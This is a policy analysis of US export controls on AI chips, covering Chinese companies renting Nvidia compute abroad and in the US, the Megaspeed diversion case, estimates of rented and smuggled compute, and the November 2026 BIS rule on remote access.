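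Nvidia and Sacks opposed the bill. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared it to the Diffusion Rule and objected that it would delay exports even of older chips that American buyers might not want. The policy analyst Paul Triolo disputed the claim of a shortage, arguing that high demand for rented chips didn't prove that Nvidia was unable to supply new ones. His distinction was reasonable, but in August 2026 Nvidia told analysts that supply would limit its sales.

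The Senate passed the measure on October 9, 2025, as part of its annual defence bill. The House version didn't include it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes this as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon as well as for the measure's sponsors.

The H200 rule, which came a few weeks later, included a weaker form of the idea. It caps exports and requires exporters to promise that they won't delay American orders. The promise explicitly covers factory capacity, but it covers memory only indirectly, if a shortage delays those orders. BIS says it will check exporters' certificates, but the rule doesn't give American GPU cloud companies a right to demand the chips first.

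## ByteDance and Moonshot AI: renting chips that cannot be shipped to China

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's best chips have often rented them abroad. Until BIS introduced a licence requirement for many of these rentals in November 2026, a company without a Chinese parent could buy the chips, install them in a third country such as Malaysia or Norway, and sell a Chinese customer access over the internet. ByteDance has rented chips this way on a large scale. A White House official accused Moonshot AI of using chips in Thailand, and the release of its Kimi K3 model led BIS to review the practice.

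### Why renting was lawful

The 2023 licence requirement depended on who received the chips. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to have B200s delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, but not to rent the same chips from a British or Malaysian company. A data centre executive in Singapore called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the latest hardware and to stay within the rules, according to TechSpot.

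Renting also gave them access to Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200s they could import under licence. A Chinese company could rent as many Blackwells as it could find and pay for.

### ByteDance's cluster in Norway

Nscale, the British GPU cloud that is also installing chips for Microsoft in Texas, was one of ByteDance's suppliers. ByteDance rented 2,304 Nvidia B200s from Nscale in Norway and accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* investigation described in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026).

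Nscale ran the data centre and supplied the chips. The customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), Nscale's filings for its planned US stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An investor could easily have missed that most of Nscale's revenue came from a Chinese group. Export law would also have allowed ByteDance to rent the chips under its own name, because neither it nor Spring took delivery of them.

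A B200 calculates about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster equals roughly 5,200 H100s. At an illustrative price of $3 per B200 per hour, it would bring in about $60 million a year. Nscale's business with China has since become much larger, with about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to another *Financial Times* report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One of the deals lets Tencent use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia.

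### Landlords, lenders and 36,000 chips in Malaysia

In Malaysia, ByteDance has used a separate landlord, Bridge Data Centres. Bridge was founded in Singapore in 2017 and runs sites in India, Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2026). The American investment firm Bain Capital helped set it up, and California's public employees' pension fund is among its backers. Bridge opened a site in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022, and in 2025 it secured about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation that reported these details.

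Bridge's lenders finance buildings, which another tenant could use if ByteDance left. Financing the chips is riskier, and the companies that buy them can be very small. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian firm, would buy about 36,000 B200s for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. The server assembler Aivres would supply them for about $2.5 billion. W.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Aolani told the newspaper it was then running hardware worth about $100 million.

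The order was therefore 25 times the size of Aolani's existing business. A company that small could hardly raise $2.5 billion on its own credit, so whoever financed the chips was presumably relying on ByteDance's promise to pay, much as CoreWeave's lenders rely on Meta's. This made no difference under export law, because Aolani would own the chips and didn't count as Chinese, even if nearly all the money to pay for them eventually came from China.

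The 36,000 chips in this single rental deal provide the computing power of about 82,000 H100s, as much as Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's entire Horinger site.

ByteDance still wanted to buy more chips for use in China. It planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sales, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Few licensed chips reached the mainland, so rented chips became more important.

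### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's benchmark results came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring top Nvidia chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

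Little else is known about the computing power behind K3. The accusation didn't establish how many chips Moonshot used, or whether it trained the model on the chips in Thailand. K3's scores don't show how much computing power it used either, because a lab can also approach the leaders through efficient design or by distilling their models.

Whether Moonshot broke the law would depend on how the chips got to Thailand. If a Thai company bought them honestly and rented them out, Moonshot could use them legally. If someone obtained them by lying about the buyer, the export was illegal, and US law also forbids anyone who knows of such a violation from using the chips. Moonshot might not be able to tell the two cases apart, because in both it would be renting a remote cluster.

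The White House had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a review. They listed the countries where black markets moved chips into China and, separately, those where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for enforcement staff because it covered legal activity. But Kimi K3 had made it look as though legal rentals could undo much of what the chip controls were meant to achieve, and BIS had little information about those rentals.

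The government had been slow to act on rentals. Commerce had shelved several draft rules, including one meant to address fears of diversion by limiting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS's powers mainly covered physical goods, so officials weren't sure they could regulate a cloud service. The House had passed a bill to give them that authority, but the Senate hadn't.

### How much Chinese companies rent

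Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The May 2026 paper *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore sets an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, it starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves about 16 million. American AI labs use about 5 million of those, and further deductions leave about 9 million that cloud companies could rent to anyone. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

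The true figure is probably much closer to the lower limit, because the 9 million also serve every bank, start-up and university that rents AI chips. Undisclosed deals would push it above 670,000, but some reported deals are for clusters that don't exist yet. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays the same figure for 2026 from the *South China Morning Post*, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the new licence requirement. The table compares these estimates with China's other sources of compute.

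| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| All chips in China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| Smuggled chips, included in that total | 660,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Rented abroad, reported deals only | 670,000 |
| Rented abroad in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Rented abroad by the end of 2027, forecast | 2.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use the computing power of 2.8 million chips, including rented ones, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If they rent about 1 million, rentals make up roughly a third of the total. Rhodium Group's seven-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute already includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Removing a third of China's share would raise the ratio to about 10.5 to one and, by the formula used earlier, lengthen the US lead by about four months.

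South-East Asia is the best-documented location. The *New York Times* investigation used investment filings, trade records and industry data to examine 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. By the end of September 2026, American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into China-linked companies in the region.

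A third of the buildings could hold much more or much less than a third of the chips. A data centre also counts among the 29 even if only one of its customers is Chinese. But Chinese demand could be larger than the count suggests. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes Chinese firms as dominant in the region's rental market, which excludes hyperscalers' own data centres.

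### Renting inside the United States

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in the United States, so nothing is exported. In 2024 *The Information* reported that Oracle was renting H100 servers in the United States to ByteDance for training AI models, according to Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*.

In December 2026, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group founded by Konstantin Pilz, published a report identifying six routes by which China gets AI compute. It estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover. ByteDance accounts for most of this share and will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg,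 2026) reports a range of 10,000 to 200,000 for that estimate.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, ByteDance's American rentals come to 150,000, within a range of 25,000 to 500,000. If 150,000 is most of the 13%, China's remote access as a whole must be at least

150,000 / 0.13 ≈ 1.15 million

H100-equivalents. This fits the other estimates of about 1 million, although the researchers may have worked from some of the same data.

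Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese spending on computing in American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At CoreWeave's prices for long contracts, 60,000 Blackwells would cost $2.4 billion to $3 billion a year, and 200,000 would cost $8 billion to $10 billion. The forecast is higher than these figures. SemiAnalysis is probably counting several years of contracts, or else ByteDance rents more than the Center's central estimate.

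Some of these chips may have little to do with Chinese AI research. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which needs a lot of computing to recommend and moderate videos for its many users. Chinese companies also have a reason to do their more sensitive work outside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks they probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders.

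### Renting compared with owning

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied it was a loophole. Nvidia sells the chips to the operators, so it benefits if the rentals continue. But his first statement is the best argument for restricting rentals, because if renting is as good as owning, a ban on shipping Blackwells to China achieves little while ByteDance can use them in Malaysia.

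For training, he is close to right. The customer uploads its data, runs the same software it would run at home and downloads the result. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter is an 8-bit number, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer that in under 15 minutes. After that, the customer still has the model even if the cluster is switched off. Tan concludes that if the United States keeps trying to limit China's access to frontier AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form.

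The opposing view is that it's better for Chinese companies to use chips in Norway or Virginia than in Inner Mongolia. The owner can end the service, whereas the United States can't recover a chip that has reached China. The customer can't take the chips apart to study them and keeps none when the contract ends. A Chinese military laboratory would also be unwise to run secret work on a foreign company's machines. Renting also sends foreign operators and Nvidia money that might otherwise have gone to Huawei, though Huawei can't meet the demand it already has.

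Losing access to rented chips would most disrupt running models for users, which requires chips every day. A lab that lost its rented cluster halfway through a training run would also lose time, even if it had saved its progress. In November 2026, Chinese companies rushed to reserve computing capacity abroad because they feared new US restrictions, and one large Chinese cloud provider discussed securing such capacity, according to a Reuters report in International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that month that the restrictions would limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power and slow their next models, as Faisal reports.

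But an operator has little reason to cut a customer off when most of its revenue comes from that customer, as Nscale's did in 2025. The United States can pressure foreign operators by threatening to withhold their next chips, which is a strong threat during a shortage. To use that threat well, officials need to know which customers are a problem, and the operator itself may not know.

### What an operator can see

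An operator always knows which company signed the contract, how many chips it reserved and for how long. It can also measure the servers' electricity use and network traffic. How much more it can see depends mostly on who runs the software, and large customers usually rent bare-metal servers and install their own.

| Information | Customer runs the software | Operator runs the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
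| Company that signed and paid | Yes | Yes |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes | Yes |
| Power use and volume of data | Yes | Yes |
| Start and end of each job | Only by guessing from power and traffic | Yes |
| Code, training data and model | No, if the customer encrypts them | Often possible, but contracts usually forbid it |

Power use and network traffic can often be used to tell whether chips are training a model or serving users. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Little data leaves the building. When a model is answering users' questions, activity varies with the time of day and data flows in and out constantly. A customer that wanted to hide a training run could obscure these patterns by running other jobs at the same time, but this would slow the training somewhat.

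The operator can also work out the most computing a customer could have done:

chips × operations per second × share of full speed × seconds

A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of full speed, ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway would need about 18 months to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model. Nscale could therefore be fairly sure that nobody had trained such a model on that cluster alone within a year. The 36,000 chips in Malaysia could reach that level in about five weeks. But Aolani can't tell from this calculation whether ByteDance trained one large model or a hundred small ones. ByteDance could also spread the work across several operators, each of which would see only its own part.

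The purpose of the work is even harder to discover. A model that recommends videos and one that searches for weaknesses in software can use the same number of chips and amount of power. To tell them apart, the operator would have to read the customer's code or test the finished model. Few customers would agree to that, and recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data to protect it even from someone with physical access to the server.

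Checking who the customer is looks more practical, but the real user can rent through a local subsidiary or a reseller. An operator would have to ask who owns Spring (SG), and whether Spring lets anyone else use the chips. Nvidia's compliance, finance and field staff clear every cloud partner before it can receive products, according to a spokesperson quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. That process examines the company buying the chips and can easily miss the people who later use them. Nvidia lists more than 1,000 cloud partners, about a third of them in Asia, and until November 2026 they included Megaspeed, a Singapore GPU cloud accused of diverting chips to China.

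## Megaspeed: a Singapore GPU cloud accused of diverting chips

Like ByteDance's suppliers, Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, which US rules allowed at the time. It faces more serious accusations that it hid who controlled it and that some of its chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on either accusation.

### From computer games to Nvidia servers

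Megaspeed started as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. The Singapore arm dates from 2015, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). In March 2023 it changed its name and passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, became managing director. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, took over all the shares. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

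In the same month, the United States began to require licences for chip sales to companies with a Chinese parent. Megaspeed had left 7Road's ownership in March, seven months before BIS published that rule, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. A company that hoped to buy Nvidia chips also had an honest reason to cut ties with Chinese owners.

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. In the year to June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Most came from Aivres, the Californian company that was later to supply ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese technology company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. As an American company, Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely.

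Published totals for Megaspeed's business differ widely because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly $2 billion | Shipments to Speedmatrix in Malaysia | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data | 2023 to November 2025 |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in internal records | 2024 and 2025 |

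Bloomberg's $4.6 billion figure is the best guide to what arrived. It covers about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. Reuters compiled the $13.3 billion figure from Megaspeed's records, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total can count the same server more than once, for instance when a customer's deposit helps pay for a purchase that also appears as a contract. It also includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed subsidiaries, and some orders may never have been delivered.

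Much of the hardware went to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where Megaspeed used sites at Sedenak Tech Park and Nusajaya Tech Park. It also had chips in Indonesia.

### Two years from investigation to blacklist

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after finding suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. That September, a BIS official visited the Sedenak site and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Smugglers sometimes show inspectors boxed chips and then ship them elsewhere, so the visit increased officials' concern. The officials shared their concerns with Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian governments.

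In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US government describes as its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

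Nvidia's public statements gave little sign of this. In October 2025 it told *The New York Times* that its staff had just visited Megaspeed and found "no evidence of diversion". It confirmed that Megaspeed hadn't ordered anything for months but didn't explain why. Nvidia also continued to list the company as a cloud partner.

The case became a political issue in November 2026, when Jensen Huang's personal ties to Alice Huang, who is not a relative, contributed to his brief departure from Nvidia. In *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, 吳 (2026) writes that newspapers reported Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. In *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, 黃 (2026) writes that Commerce officials replied that no senior official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or to interfere.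 On November 17 the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement that presents the handover to Justice as the next step after the June inspection. The statement doesn't date the handover, so it doesn't establish what happened in August.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23. According to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), these were the list's first additions since October 2025. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the publicity probably hastened the listing. The listing goes further than Nvidia's ban because every supplier now needs a licence to send Megaspeed anything subject to US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS will deny applications by default.

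The other six are Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, three more Megaspeed affiliates, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. BIS gave a "significant risk" of diversion as its reason. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't say in the rule that a diversion took place. BIS can list a company on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs to convict it.

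### The evidence for each claim

#### Renting to Chinese customers

The evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies is strong. A human resources manager told *The New York Times* that most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a later report by the newspaper that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. The records Reuters reviewed include agreements between Megaspeed and Apex for computing capacity through 2028.

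*Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those records also show $3.6 billion of deposits from Apex. The deposits equal 78% of the value of Megaspeed's known imports, although some of the money may have been for hardware that never arrived. Large advance payments are normal for GPU clouds, but buying chips on behalf of a Chinese company could be illegal even where renting them to it was not. Whether Alibaba was renting the chips or was their real buyer would depend on who could decide where they went and who would keep them when the contract ended.

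Alibaba says Apex was listed by mistake because it "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to U.S. export restrictions", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The quoted denial covers smuggling chips but not renting them.

#### Concealing who controlled it

Megaspeed's official records don't reliably show who ran it. They show that Alice Huang ceased to be managing director in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive 19 months later. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Before joining the company, she ran a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. The human resources manager said most of the directors lived in China and that Tan was never in the office. Reporters looking for Swiftdata found an accounting firm at one address and, after Swiftdata moved, an interior design firm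 at another.

All this suggests that Tan may have been holding the shares for someone else. It doesn't show that the shares belonged to a Chinese company, which would have made the chip purchases illegal. Nvidia's compliance team looked into the ownership and concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

#### Sending chips to China

The claim that chips physically went to China rests mainly on a gap between the number Megaspeed imported and the number found at its sites. Customs data show that it imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's staff found only about 86,000 in servers and racks when they catalogued the sites, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes. About 50,000 chips, or 37%, are unaccounted for. Epoch AI puts their computing power at roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than that of Huawei's entire Horinger site.

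The missing chips could have been in a warehouse waiting for a building to open, or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. But running 50,000 chips takes about 100 megawatts, and a data centre that size is hard to overlook. If Megaspeed still has the chips, it should be able to show them to inspectors or produce the electricity bills. The company said on November 12 that a US law firm would inventory all its chips.

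Officials told *The New York Times* in 2025 that they suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence. A few days later, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) published a letter calling Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion", which was more than the newspaper had established. The internal records Reuters saw don't show chips reaching China either, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). Kagi News also reports that Nvidia has received a subpoena, but the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang.

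The US government has gone much further in another case. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, against three people accused of diverting American-assembled servers to China. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company and that at least $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. These allegations are also unproven, but they include a route, a period and an amount, and the US government hasn't published anything so specific about Megaspeed.

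### How much the smuggling estimate depends on two cases

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents draws on both cases. One part of the method starts from alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro accounts for half and Megaspeed's missing chips for 39%. Epoch AI then lowers the figure for allegations that may be false and raises it for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

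The other part estimates how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many chips each sells a year. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of diversions. If Megaspeed's chips were found in Johor, the estimate based on diversions would fall, but the one based on dealers would stay the same. Epoch AI already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips. The Megaspeed case therefore matters more to how much smuggling goes through GPU clouds than to whether large-scale smuggling exists.

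### Tracing chips through public records

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, describes its search for smuggled chips in a September 2026 report. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined three kinds of records:

- Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million.
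- Trade data from 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- Company registers showed that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

Shipping records and procurement contracts can be very detailed. One shipping record obtained by *The New York Times* lists $25.4 million of servers that Aivres sent by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024. It includes the server model and identifies the chips as H800s. At the address for Speedmatrix, reporters found a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a contract in which a Chinese state institute bought four A100s from a supplier that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor.

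C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it. But sellers often hide restricted chips in large orders with many other products, and a customs form may describe a server without mentioning the chips inside. The shipments that C4ADS traced are worth 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports. Kondi thinks they "almost certainly understate" the real volume, which is reasonable, but the records can't show by how much.

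Customs data also can't show what happened after a legal import. The data prove that Speedmatrix brought servers into Malaysia, but if someone later drove those servers to a port and declared them as ordinary computers, no record would connect the two journeys unless it included serial numbers. A company register names the legal owner but not the person who gives that owner instructions. C4ADS lists Megaspeed as an example of unclear ownership, separately from the shipments it traced to China.

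### Why GPU clouds are hard to check

A GPU cloud can order 10,000 Nvidia chips without attracting the attention that a university would. Megaspeed's website offers the same Nvidia systems as its competitors do. Rapid growth isn't suspicious in itself either, since CoreWeave also grew quickly.

Unopened boxes are weak evidence too, because chips often arrive before the building is ready. GPU clouds also have legitimate reasons to move servers between sites, for example when a customer leaves or a building with cheaper power opens. Each move gives the company an explanation if chips aren't where an inspector saw them earlier.

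The supply chain makes the chips harder to track. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, which sold servers to Speedmatrix, which ran them for tenants. Nvidia could see how many chips Aivres bought but needed other companies' records to know where each one went. Even an inspector who found every server in place would know little about the tenants, because customers usually run their own software.

BIS wrongly listed PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, as a Malaysian company. Malaysia's trade ministry answered that no such company operated in Malaysia. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips had only passed through his country and that Singapore was asking Washington for more information.

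### Location checks, inspections and ownership checks

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip hasn't gone far, as long as nobody has copied the secret key it uses to sign replies. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because networks are often slow.

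Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips. Nvidia has developed location-checking software, but in December 2025 it described the software as optional for customers, and a smuggler would not install it. Compulsory checks might also deter honest buyers. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, they cited American proposals for tracking chips.

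Location checks would have been useful in Megaspeed's case, even though they can't locate a chip in a box. They could have confirmed that the 86,000 installed chips were in Malaysia or Indonesia, and would have given investigators a list of the 50,000 that didn't respond. They wouldn't have shown who was renting the chips or who controlled Megaspeed.

Inspectors can look for the silent chips, but they need to choose what to look at. If they walk through a data centre and count the servers, they see only what the operator has put there. A better method is to pick serial numbers at random from the seller's records and ask to see those chips. If 37% of Megaspeed's chips were missing, the chance of finding all of a sample of ten would be

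0.63^10 ≈ 1%

Even a small sample would therefore have revealed a gap of this size. For the check to work, the operator would have to show inspectors the chips before it had time to bring them in from elsewhere, and chips in storage would have to count as found. An inspection shows only where chips are on that day, and American agents can't carry one out abroad without the host government's cooperation.

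Of these measures, only ownership checks could have stopped the sales before they started. Nvidia checked Megaspeed but relied on who owned its shares. It would have learned more by asking where the money came from, since a new company with one director and no obvious source of funds was spending billions of dollars. *The New York Times* couldn't find the source in 2025. The deposits from Apex now explain part of the funding, and an exporter could have asked for the contracts behind them.

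After officials identify a suspicious company, its owners can set up another. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would automatically extend an Entity List entry to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The government suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, BIS has to find and name each new subsidiary of Megaspeed individually. The rule also wouldn't cover a company that the same people controlled through a different shareholder.

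## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Megaspeed did not need a US licence to rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required data centres outside the United States to get one before giving such customers more than a modest amount of computing power. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to five countries, four of them in South-East Asia.

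The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still change it after reading public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen that happen before. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology. The new term doesn't refer to AI beyond human ability.

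### When a rental needs a licence

BIS advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule controls the chips and what a data centre does with them, which makes it narrower than news reports often suggest when they say it treats remote access as an export.

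Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a controlled chip needs a licence if they know that it is going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking. The rule also directs chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

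Suppose the GPU cloud in Osaka bought H100s for Japanese customers, giving its supplier no reason for suspicion, and a year later decides to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer within Japan, even though the chips don't move, so the owner or operator needs the licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original purchase.

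The owner also cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American parts. If the owner knows about the Chinese customer, the rule covers a foreign-made server that contains even one controlled chip of US origin.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by using several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. The rule is less clear about how to count customers. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, none is near the threshold, but together they exceed it. A cautious operator would add up the computing power that all ten rent.

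The wording also affects customers with no connection to China. The licence requirement applies to chips destined for a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, and the summary of the rule doesn't limit the requirement to the chips those companies will use. A supplier may therefore need a licence to send chips to that data centre, even if they are for a local bank.

BIS will consider applications case by case. This is more generous than its policy on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, for which the January rule in the Federal Register (2026) keeps a presumption of denial. A Chinese company now has these options for getting H200s or their computing power:

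| Arrangement | Licence for this customer | BIS's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import H200s into China from the United States | Yes | Case by case |
| Buy H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Rent less than that in Malaysia | No | None |
| Rent any amount in the United States | No | None |

Case-by-case review leaves the government free to approve some rentals, for instance as part of a trade deal with China.

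### Existing customers and video recommendations

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. Applying by then isn't enough. Since US agencies normally allow themselves up to 90 days to decide an application, even a company that applied on the first day might not get an answer in time.

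The grace period covers computing power that a data centre was already providing. Earlier in November, Chinese companies rushed to reserve capacity abroad. If a cluster they reserved wasn't yet running when the rule appeared, the operator apparently has to get a licence before switching it on for them. If the cluster was already running, the companies may have gained only three months of access by rushing.

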